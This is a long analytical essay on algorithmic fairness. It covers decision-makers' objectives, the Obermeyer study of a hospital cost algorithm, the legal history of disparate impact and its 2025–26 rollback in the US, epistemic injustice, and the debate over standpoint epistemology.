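The people running the scheme may never have thought about Ana's or Ben's welfare. Perhaps they chose Ana because she was more likely to finish the course, which would improve their completion rate. The calculation shows what their choice amounts to if we treat it as a judgment about welfare.

Kasy and Abebe suggest that these weights are one measure of people's "effective social power", but that seems doubtful. If the scheme had chosen between Ana and Ben by coin toss, Ana would have had no power over the outcome, yet their formula would give her exactly 2.5 times Ben's weight. This is because a planner who is indifferent between the two must value Ana's smaller gain as highly as Ben's larger one. The weights are more useful for finding out whose gains a policy prioritizes, though an analyst still has to estimate how much the rejected people would have gained.

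### Health costs as a stand-in for health

The best-known evidence on the choice of target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

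Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores and the medical and insurance records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score by other measures, including blood pressure and the severity of diabetes.

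The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. An audit of calibration against cost, the algorithm's target, would have found little wrong. The problem was that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to barriers such as transport and work, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and how it treats them, including possible discrimination.

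"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" reports a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the algorithm's cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for a care-management program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of those the cost model ranked highest, and 26.7% when the target was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only a little worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Doctors could overrule the algorithm, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were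 Black, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have raised that share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer confirmed the result on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. The new target reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

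The study shows that choosing a target can matter more than choosing a fairness measure. It's less clear whether the study also shows a conflict of interest. If the programme was meant to find sick people, cost was a poor measure of the hospital's own goal, and a hospital that pursued that goal more competently would have treated Black patients better. Kasy lists the study as a case of mismeasurement. But Obermeyer and colleagues say the programme was also meant, at least in part, to save money. To that extent, cost was the decision-maker's real objective, and it differed from the patients' interest in getting care.

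### Changing the objective or the person scored

An algorithm's objective can be easier to notice when it is appalling. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes a fictional company that grinds up old people and sells them as food. Its algorithm identifies people who appear to be over 60 and have few social ties, and drones collect them.

A mock audit checks the algorithm for demographic fairness. The algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men, 33.3% of white cisgender women and less than 4% of transgender and non-binary people of any race, which the auditors decide is unacceptable. The company gathers data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and the updated algorithm selects between 41% and 57% of every group. The rate for white cisgender men is still 44.6%, so the company has become fairer by this measure by selecting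 more of everybody else. The company also gives each person ten seconds to object.

If the company had selected nobody, its rates would also have been equal. Comparing groups can't distinguish the two policies, because the comparison starts from the assumption that the company should be selecting people at all. Keyes and colleagues make this criticism themselves at the end of the paper, saying that their audit deferred to the company's priorities. Few people would claim that equal rates make any policy acceptable, so the satire refutes a view that hardly anyone holds. It is more useful for showing how habit affects which objectives get questioned. Readers immediately see what is wrong with the company's objective, but the objectives of lenders and courts are so familiar that an auditor may not think to question them.

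*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make AI models reflect many people's values instead of one set. Its fictional product lets each society decide whom to mulch, but asking more people doesn't help much if they can't choose to stop the mulching.

In the same setting, Barabas and colleagues used a risk tool to score judges instead of defendants, an example of what anthropologists call "studying up", or research on people with power. Suppose the tool predicted whether a judge would set bail that a defendant couldn't afford. The judge would then be the decision subject and have reason to worry about false positives. She might complain, as defendants can about COMPAS, that the records leave out her reasons or that the conduct of similar judges is no evidence about her.

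The reversal shows that the mathematics doesn't require the defendant to be the one scored. But a tool for scoring judges wouldn't necessarily be fair, since whoever built it would also have to decide what counts as merit in a judge.

### In defence of the decision-maker's objective

Sometimes the decision-maker and the decision subject want the same thing. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of diabetes screening. If early treatment is worth 50 times what a blood test costs, the test is worth having for anyone with more than a 2% chance of diabetes. A doctor who applies this rule does what each patient would want.

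One recommendation is to screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes, and under this rule doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To achieve statistical parity by screening 75% of both groups, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. This would harm people in both groups, because some Asian Americans would miss a test they should have and some white Americans would have a test they don't need.

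Leaving race out of the prediction does similar damage. Asian Americans have a higher risk than white Americans of the same age and weight for height, so a model that ignores race underestimates their risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that, with such a model, a 1.5% threshold works like a 3% threshold for Asian patients and a 1% threshold for white patients.

Kasy and Abebe's objection has little force here, because the doctor and the patient both want to know whether the patient has diabetes. Bail is different, since most defendants want to be released whatever their risk. Better predictions can still help some defendants. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 were rearrested about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that took sex into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety.

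Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend their argument to cases where people disagree about goals. They simulated a million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wanted both well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagreed about how to balance the two. The simulation tested five causal definitions of fairness, which concern, for example, what would have happened if an applicant had been of another race. Under each definition, the college could have found another policy that did better on both goals. The general theorem behind the simulation doesn't cover statistical parity or equal false positive rates.

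"Better" here means better by the committee's goals. An applicant admitted under a fairness rule but rejected under the alternative would lose her place, and the comparison leaves out that loss. So this part of the argument also starts from the decision-maker's objective, though a broader one than profit.

Kasy and Abebe agree with Corbett-Davies and colleagues more than one might expect. Both want to judge algorithms by their consequences instead of by parity, and Kasy and Abebe's example of the law that causes people to lose their jobs would also fit Corbett-Davies and colleagues' argument. The main difference is that Corbett-Davies and colleagues start by asking decision-makers to state their goals and face the trade-offs, while Kasy and Abebe start by asking why those people are setting the goals.

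There can be a good reason to use a public body's objective as the measure of merit. A firm chooses to pursue profit, but legislators can give a court the task of protecting public safety on behalf of people who include defendants, their families and possible victims. A court that replaced this objective with the welfare of the defendants in front of it would be ignoring many of the people it serves.

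US law also gives some weight to the objectives of private employers. In an earlier paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company had required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black employees. The court found the rule illegal because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. The disparity would have been lawful if the company had shown that the diploma was necessary for the job. Employers may therefore select by merit, but a court can check whether their measure of merit is related to the job.

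Similarly, a public mandate may cover the goal of preventing crime but not the use of rearrest to measure crime. Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports research in which adding a defendant's ZIP code to common risk models made them better at predicting rearrest but worse at predicting reoffending, because police are more active in some neighbourhoods than in others. A developer who optimised for predicting rearrest would have kept the ZIP code and served the court's actual goal less well.

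Decision-makers can also adopt the subjects' outcome as their own objective. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) builds on Kasy and Abebe's work with a method for organisations that aim to reduce an existing disparity. In one example, a hiring committee notices a gender imbalance among its applicants and works out which career fairs to attend to correct it. The committee's objective is then the same as its measure of inequality, although the committee chose to measure applications instead of, say, pay.

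## Which harms count as unfairness

The measures described so far mostly compare how one system treats different groups. If an employer puts every applicant through the same degrading interview, these measures will show no difference. Whether the interview is unfair depends on what counts as unfairness, which American lawyers were debating long before algorithms were audited.

### Acts and conditions

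Legal scholar Alan Freeman's 1978 article *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law* describes two ways of seeing racial discrimination. From the perpetrator perspective, discrimination is a series of acts that particular people inflict on others. From the victim perspective, it is a condition of life that includes lacking jobs, money and housing, and always being seen as a member of a group. Under the first view, the remedy is to stop the wrongdoer, while under the second, the problem isn't solved until the condition is gone.

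Freeman argued that two requirements, fault and causation, kept US law stuck in the perpetrator perspective. In its pure form, the fault requirement covered only deliberate discrimination, so a defendant could avoid liability by showing a good reason for an action, or no reason at all. The causation requirement made a victim isolate the harm that this particular defendant had done, even if repairing it would make no difference while other conditions stayed the same. Suppose a prejudiced foreman turned away a Black worker who had also attended a bad school and lived far from the factory. She could sue over the foreman's decision, but winning would not improve her schooling or shorten her journey.

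Freeman's main example was *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. By the time he wrote, Black children had a right to attend schools that officials had not segregated on purpose, but no right to an integrated school or to one funded as well as white children's schools. Freeman pointed out the irony that under legal segregation they could at least have sued for equal resources.

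### From bad actors to bad data

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that work on algorithms has inherited the perpetrator perspective. Researchers look for an engineer with blind spots, a tainted dataset or a faulty feature. Many accept that nobody meant any harm and that biases "sneak in" from society. Hoffmann replies that these researchers have stopped looking for intent but still look for a single source, with "bad data" or "bad algorithms" in place of bad actors. They then treat any harm they can't trace to a faulty part as someone else's problem or as a fact of history. Hoffmann also criticises a narrow focus on goods such as jobs and loans, and courts' habit of considering race and sex one at a time.

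Cost was a faulty target for the hospital algorithm to predict, but choosing a better one doesn't remove the barriers that made it harder for Black patients to get care.

Unequal outcomes sometimes arise without any faulty component. Narayanan (2025) cites a study of Kentucky's introduction of risk assessment for bail in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but the tool was no more biased than the judges' own discretion. Judges in mostly white rural counties had become more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

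Suppose, for example, that release rates rise by 20 percentage points in rural counties and 5 in urban ones, regardless of race. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants live in rural counties, the white release rate rises by 17 points and the Black rate by 8. An auditor could check the tool, its data and every judge without finding anyone who treated the races differently.

### Harms that equal rates leave in place

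Narayanan, who gave the 2018 tutorial on definitions of fairness, now thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is usually a category error, because an algorithm's statistical properties have little to do with what happens to people. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might never commit. Some legal scholars object to that no matter who the defendants are, and comparing groups can't show whether that objection is right.

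In a survey Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson gauged how bad jail is by asking people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. They found that even short stays do grave harm, so a court could justify detaining only people at extremely high risk of serious crime. They also concluded that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a court that detained people at 28% risk, a threshold implied by one of the cost ratios Chouldechova cited, would do serious harm even if its error rates were identical for every group.

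A tool that doesn't work can also look fair. Some employers screen applicants with automated video interviews, or with a game that records how long a player waits before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan calls such tools elaborate random number generators. German journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, and found that it gave the same video a much higher score when they added glasses to the candidate or a bookshelf to the background.

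A real random number generator would do well on several fairness measures. In the earlier hiring example, 500 of 1,000 applicants from the east side of a city were qualified, and 200 of 1,000 from the west side. If the employer hired 40% of them at random, it could expect these results:

| | East side | West side |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
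| False negative rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Positive predictive value | 200 of 400 (50%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The employer satisfies statistical parity and equalised odds, and fails only on predictive value. It also rejects 420 of the 700 qualified applicants. The employer in the original example hired about as many people and rejected only 135 qualified ones, but failed all of these tests.

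Narayanan himself objects that applicants find it demeaning to perform for a machine and guess what will score well. That could be true even if the tool worked no worse than ordinary interviews, which he says aren't very effective either. He suspects that employers don't much care whether the software works, because it is cheap and helps them avoid admitting that they can't tell who will do the job well. An employer that held an open lottery would at least be honest with applicants about that.

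People can also suffer because they have no way to appeal. Suppose two welfare offices have the same error rate, each wrongly accusing 2% of claimants in every group of fraud. In one, staff check the file within a week if the claimant objects, while the other stops the payments and won't discuss it. Narayanan says governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, based on flawed data and with no chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the scandal over such a system led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign. Narayanan finds that organisations are more willing to fix statistical disparities than to provide appeals, partly because appeals need staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to automate.

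Some burdens are visible only across many systems. Employers use balloon games to hire shop and call-centre workers, but seldom to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build the games. A shop worker who applies to 15 chains may have to pass 15 automated tests, while an engineer who applies to 15 firms talks to a person at each. This can happen even if every chain treats its own applicants alike. Narayanan says that none of the dozens of definitions of fairness covers this burden, because they tend to address one decision-making system at a time.

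A measure with a wider boundary could detect it, though. Researchers could ask job seekers on low and high incomes how many automated tests they had taken. A welfare office could publish how long people in each group wait for it to correct a mistake. So these harms can be measured, at least in part, but an employer checking its own software has little reason to measure them and no data on what its applicants go through elsewhere.

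### The status quo as a baseline

A measure can also miss a harm because of its baseline. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it. Equalised odds fits this description and statistical parity doesn't, as the earlier example of the employer with perfect predictions showed. Green (2022) explains in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the label refers to how these measures take existing social conditions as a neutral starting point.

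Green considers what a perfect risk assessment would do. Given the rearrest rates in Broward County, it would label 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as high risk, and it would satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. Green believes that some of the difference in risk is real and not just a product of biased policing, but that past and present discrimination caused it. Like Hellman, he objects that a court acting on these predictions would punish Black people for an earlier injustice.

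Whether a perfectly accurate tool would make things worse depends on what it replaced. ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS gave high-risk scores to about 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants, so a perfectly accurate tool would halve that gap. But Kasy and Abebe estimate that the gap in jail time would barely change. Green accepts that accurate predictions could help low-risk Black defendants whom a judge might otherwise stereotype, but he worries that everyone would then regard the remaining gap as natural.

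*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, recounts Rodrigo Ochigame's research on American civil rights and feminist campaigners who objected to insurers setting prices by risk group. The industry replied that fairness was a complex technical matter. The argument then shifted from whether insurers should classify people by risk to whether their predictions were accurate, which benefited insurers by making risk classification the baseline.

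Green calls the usual approach formal fairness because its only test is whether a decision treats people alike given their characteristics at that moment. He proposes a broader approach, substantive fairness, in which reformers first ask whether the disparities reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision would make that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, as it would be for Hedden's rooms of people with coins, formal fairness is enough. Otherwise, before asking whether an algorithm would help, reformers should try to reduce the disparities themselves or the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision.

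For bail, reducing the disparities could mean improving access to education and housing, which Green says reduces crime. Reducing the harm could mean detaining fewer people or offering support to those judged high-risk. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can also support such reforms, and several states use them to help clear old criminal records.

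Green describes his approach as an escape from the impossibility results. The theorems still hold, but if base rates were equal, even an imperfect tool could satisfy the competing measures. If a high-risk score led to help finding a job instead of jail, unequal error rates would do less damage. A judge at a bail hearing can't bring about either change and still has to decide whom to release, so Green's proposals are less useful to her than to legislators and campaigners.

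### Being disbelieved, or lacking the words

Some harms affect people as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls these epistemic injustice and describes two forms. *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness* (Edenberg and Wood, 2023) applies both to algorithms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts a group needs to make sense of its experience. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who experienced it had trouble explaining what was wrong, and others could dismiss it as harmless flirting.

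A loan applicant who repaid a neighbourhood savings circle for ten years could be harmed in two ways, even if she got the loan. A loan officer might doubt her account because of prejudice against people like her. She might also sense that something is wrong with a credit score based only on bank debt, but be unable to explain it in terms the lender would understand.

Edenberg and Wood say that most definitions of fairness cover only allocative harms, in which a system withholds a resource or an opportunity. For example, a woman might get a lower credit limit than her husband although they share a financial history. These definitions leave out representational harms, in which a system reinforces a group's low status. In 2015, for instance, a Google Photos user found that it had labelled his Black friends as gorillas. Edenberg and Wood argue that many such harms are epistemic injustices, because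 demeaning images affect whom people take to be an expert or a criminal.

That connection seems weak in the Google case, because the label was insulting to the people in the photographs whether or not anyone believed them less afterwards. Epistemic injustice fits better when a system's output conflicts with a person's own account, as when a welfare office must decide between a fraud score and a claimant's explanation.

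Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put numbers on these harms. They define a deficit as the distance between a person's ideal condition, I\*, and her actual condition, I:

Δ = |I\* − I|

For testimonial injustice, I\* is how reliable a speaker is and I is how much credibility she gets. If a witness is right 90% of the time but people treat her as if she were right only 60% of the time, her deficit is 0.3.

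They also borrow indices from economics that measure how unevenly something is distributed. One of their examples is a professional network like LinkedIn, which decides whose posts to promote. Suppose five men and five women write equally good posts and share 100 views. If everyone gets 10 views, the distribution is equal. If one man and one woman get 42 each and the other eight people get 2 each, men and women still average 10, so comparing the averages shows no difference between the sexes. The Hoover index is the share of the total that would have to be redistributed for everyone to have the same amount. It is zero in the first case and 64% in the second. A network could move from the first distribution to the second by repeatedly promoting people who were already popular.

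Quaresmini and colleagues say that their numbers are proxies and don't capture the whole wrong. Credibility also shouldn't always be equal, because some people know more than others, and somebody has to decide what I\* is. If a platform set I\* by estimating people's reliability from how much attention their past posts had received, it would rate the people it had ignored as unreliable, and their measured deficits would shrink or disappear. The measure of the platform's unfairness would then reflect the platform's own perspective.

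### The US retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine behind both the effects test in lending and the ruling against Duke Power's diploma requirement. Green regards it as a partial move towards substantive equality. The doctrine drops Freeman's requirement of fault but still needs a defendant and a policy to challenge.

The federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact standard. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that opposed disparate-impact rules and asked agencies not to enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. In 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from credit rules. That June, the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate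 Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports. The Education Department followed in July. It will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to Ma (2026) in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on discrimination at work, has made similar changes. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the commission voted in October to rescind 2012 guidance for employers that screen applicants with criminal histories. On December 8 it voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. It also voted 2–1 that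 day to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) explains that the commission had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. Without them, it will have more difficulty detecting disparities.

The statutes have changed less than their enforcement. TrustList notes that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Pupils have less protection. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private parties have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which covers schools that receive federal money, so pupils depended on the department to enforce the rule it has now withdrawn.

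Supporters of the repeal think the old rule punished schools that had done nothing wrong. Bader (2026), in *Education Department Repeals Harmful Disparate-Impact Regulations Used To Undermine School Safety*, complains that different rates of discipline put school districts at risk of federal action even if they enforced their policies neutrally. Suppose a school suspends anyone who is late ten times, and 12% of Black pupils and 6% of white pupils are suspended as a result. If teachers apply the rule to everybody, Bader would see no discrimination. A pupil who is late because her bus is unreliable might agree with him on every fact about how the school enforces the rule, but still ask why it suspends people for lateness at all.

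### Problems with treating a condition as unfair

The obvious difficulty with the pupil's complaint is that the school doesn't run the buses. A condition usually has many causes and no clear defendant. Freeman recognised that people who consider themselves innocent resent having to contribute to a remedy. Under the perpetrator perspective, a school or an employer at least knows what it must not do.

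However, people can be responsible for fixing something without being to blame for it. A city can repair a dangerous junction without finding out whose fault it was. Similarly, the places that stopped jailing people for minor offences didn't have to prove that any judge was racist. This reply works better for governments than for companies, which may reasonably ask why they should pay.

A 2016 investigation of Amazon's free same-day delivery found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white ones to have the service in their neighbourhood. Amazon said that it had chosen the neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but he doesn't claim to know how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should have to remedy, or who should decide.

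His uncertainty points to another objection, that the victim perspective has no stopping point. The four-fifths rule is arbitrary, but an employer can tell when it has complied. Green's questions about social hierarchy narrow the inquiry somewhat, but he accepts that the answers are politically contested.

Perhaps reformers don't need a stopping point. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and only find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. On this view, a city council can decide whether a new bus route is worth the money without first agreeing on what a just city would be like. The argument is less helpful in court, where a judge has to decide whether the defendant has broken the law.

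Measuring disparities has also led to improvements. Narayanan's examples include Facebook, which changed how it targets advertisements, and Amazon, which scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women. British police altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. After researchers measured the gap in the hospital algorithm, its maker worked on a better target for it to predict. People who disagree about social hierarchy can still agree that a false positive rate of 45% is higher than one of 24%.

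Narayanan credits the fairness movement with these successes, which he thinks would not have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. But he says they have been few, mostly in cases where the algorithm itself was the problem and fixing it didn't raise a larger political question. Many scholars suspect that small fixes also delay bigger reforms, though Narayanan says this is hard to test.

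He would leave the larger questions to democratic politics, although he acknowledges that redistribution is unpopular with the American public. That is risky for anyone who wants the law to recognise more harms, because the officials now withdrawing the disparate-impact rules answer to an elected president. The people a system harms are often a minority and can be outvoted. Giving their view of what counts as a harm more weight than their votes would need some other justification, such as that they know something about the harm that most voters don't.

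## What standpoint epistemology claims, and the objections to it

Proponents of standpoint epistemology, a theory of knowledge, argue that people with little power can sometimes understand an unfair arrangement better than the people who run it. If they are right about lending or bail, a lender or court that defines fairness without input from the people it decides about misses information as well as neglecting their interests.

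### Three theses and their authors

Standpoint epistemology goes back to Marx and his followers, who thought factory workers were better placed than factory owners to see that the owners were exploiting them. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, describe how feminist scholars adapted this idea. Marx had overlooked women's caring, cleaning and childbearing, which made everybody else's work possible. Dorothy Smith, in the 1970s, and Nancy Hartsock, in 1983, argued that this labour gave women insights that men lacked.

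Later standpoint theorists disagree about a good deal, but they generally accept some version of three theses:

1. Knowledge is situated. People's social positions and material circumstances affect what they experience, and so shape and limit what they know.
2. A standpoint is achieved, usually through collective effort. Nobody gets one just by belonging to a group.
3. Some marginalised standpoints have an epistemic advantage. On some matters, people who have achieved them have more accurate or more complete knowledge than people who haven't.

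Hartsock wrote that women's lives offer "a particular and privileged vantage point on male supremacy". Donna Haraway was more cautious in *Situated Knowledges*, the 1988 article that gave its usual name to the idea that knowledge is situated. She wrote only that the standpoints of subjugated people "seem to promise" better accounts of the world. In 1986, Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as outsiders within. A Black domestic worker in a white household, for example, saw the family at close range but never belonged to it.

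Sandra Harding argued that researchers of any background should start from the lives of marginalised people, because doing so leads them to questions that members of dominant groups seldom ask. She called her standard "strong objectivity", under which researchers examine their own starting assumptions as critically as their data. An auditor who calculates a bank's error rates correctly is objective in the ordinary sense, but strong objectivity would also require her to ask why the bank treats only formal loans as evidence of reliability.

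According to Alison Wylie, feminist epistemologists had largely agreed by 2003 to reject two claims that critics often attributed to them: that all members of a group think alike, and that oppressed people automatically know better.

Many claims to know better because of one's position are uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of car mechanics, who know better than drivers what is wrong with a car. It also lists what a complete standpoint theory must specify: whose position gives an advantage, on which subjects, compared with whom, which feature of the position gives the advantage and why, what kind of advantage it is, and how a person gains access to that perspective. Slogans such as "listen to the most affected" do not specify most of these.

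### The argument applied to fairness

For fairness specifications, the argument runs like this:

1. What people can know depends partly on their social position.
2. People who are subject to a decision system meet its failures at first hand, and to get by they must learn how its operators think.
3. By reflecting together on these experiences, they can achieve a standpoint.
4. People with this standpoint are better placed than the operators to answer some questions about unfairness.
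5. So if the operators write a specification without them, it will miss some unfairness.

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, supports the conclusion with an intuitive example. A city hires a designer to make a block accessible to people with physical disabilities. The designer has the training, but someone with such a disability may still know better what has to change.

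Borrowing from philosophers who study disagreement, Toole defines a person as "better placed" on a question if she has more relevant evidence or reasons more competently about it. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. But if one has drunk too much wine, or is guessing without having looked at the bill, the other is better placed.

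The "or" in this definition means that two people can each have an advantage over the other on the same question, as happens if the friend who saw the bill is also the one who drank too much. Lenders and applicants are in a similar position, because each has evidence that the other lacks. So it isn't much use asking who knows more about the fairness of lending in general, and the argument has to be about particular questions.

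### What people can see from their position

Few people would deny that social position affects knowledge. Tilton goes further and identifies three advantages that marginalised people in particular gain from theirs. They have evidence of how others enforce the social order, because it is enforced on them. They notice conflicts between what others say about them and what they know of themselves. They also have an incentive to find out what is wrong, because it harms them. A loan applicant who has never missed a payment to her savings circle, and then reads that she is a poor risk, has all three.

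It is less clear that a loan applicant must learn how the lender thinks. Standpoint theorists often support this claim with examples of people who lived close to those with power over them. The writer James Baldwin said he had spent most of his life watching white people and outwitting them to survive. A maid can overhear her employers at dinner, but a loan applicant gets the decision in a letter and may never meet the developer or find out which data the model used. People who deal with a welfare office every month probably learn more about how its staff think, though not necessarily how its software works.

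An individual also can't see a disparity between groups. In the earlier hiring example, the employer rejected 30% of qualified applicants from the west side of the city and 15% of those from the east side. Suppose 20 qualified neighbours on the west side compare letters and find that the employer rejected six of them. Even if they knew the east-side rate, they couldn't rule out bad luck, because an employer that rejected 15% of qualified applicants from both sides would still reject six or more out of 20 about 7% of the time.

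If 100 neighbours compared letters and found 30 rejections, the probability of a result at least that bad would be below one in a thousand. But to do this, they would have to find half of all the qualified west-side applicants. The employer already has everyone's files, although it may not know which rejected applicants were qualified.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to find the racial disparity in the hospital algorithm that predicted costs. A patient the algorithm passed over couldn't have known about the disparity, and may not have known there was an algorithm. But a patient who had skipped appointments because she couldn't get time off work could have told the developers why a small medical bill doesn't always mean good health. Her experience wouldn't have revealed the size of the disparity, but it might have stopped them from choosing cost as the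 target.

Experience and data can also work together. Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* describes the case of Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within a month, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted the water was safe, and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples.

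The residents correctly suspected a problem, but nobody can see or smell lead. They recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and showed that the agency's report was fraudulent. They were better placed than the agency to notice the problem, although the agency could have measured it more easily if it had been willing to.

### Whether reflection leads to one standpoint

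Applicants who compare refusal letters are doing something like what feminists in the 1970s called consciousness-raising, in which people meet to look for patterns in their experiences and try to explain them. Toole compares this to professional training. A patient who reads a file recording anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face thinks of panic attacks, while a doctor reading the same file infers high blood pressure. Similarly, someone who has learned the concept of colourism, or prejudice against darker skin, is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on more magazine covers than dark-skinned ones.

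The comparison leaves out how people know that medical training works. Doctors take examinations, and others can see whether their patients recover. A discussion group has no such check, and its members could become more confident in a mistaken explanation. Both Toole and Tilton acknowledge that it is hard to tell who has achieved a standpoint, and neither offers a test.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from their own treatment. The philosopher Lidal Dror, whose work Toole discusses, points out that marginalised people can be especially influenced by the ideology that justifies their position. A rejected applicant may conclude that people like her really are unreliable. Toole answers that consciousness-raising is meant to correct this. If so, the advantage depends on how well consciousness-raising works.

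Another difficulty is that members of the same group disagree. Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that inequalities of race, sex and other kinds intersect, so oppression takes different forms for different women. One response was to describe narrower standpoints. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists, criticised both the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement. But Tilton and Toole note that the problem recurs, because Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability.

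Harding sees these differences as useful because each woman's life raises further questions for the same inquiry. This works well for finding problems. If one applicant repaid a savings circle and another paid her rent on time for 20 years, together they know of two gaps in the lender's files.

Differences within a group are less helpful when its members have to agree on a remedy. In the hiring example, the qualified west-side applicants who were hired had reason to want a stricter standard than those who weren't hired. Even if they discussed the system at length and understood it perfectly, they could still disagree because their interests conflict.

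### The bias paradox

If everyone's knowledge is partial, it seems odd to say that anyone's is better. Philosophers call a version of this problem the bias paradox. Feminist critics objected that male bias had distorted science, and then recommended that scientists adopt feminist values, which looks like replacing one bias with another. Helen Longino raised a related objection, that standpoint theorists can't decide which standpoints deserve more trust without circular reasoning. If only people with the right standpoint can recognise it, other people have no reason to believe them.

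The simplest answer is that views can be partial without being equally partial. Someone who has seen two rooms of a house knows more about it than someone who has seen one, though neither has seen all of it. People with different standpoints can also check particular claims against the same evidence. If a lender says an applicant has no history of repayment, she can show the lender her savings circle's ledger. The lender can read the ledger, or have it checked for forgery, without sharing her standpoint.

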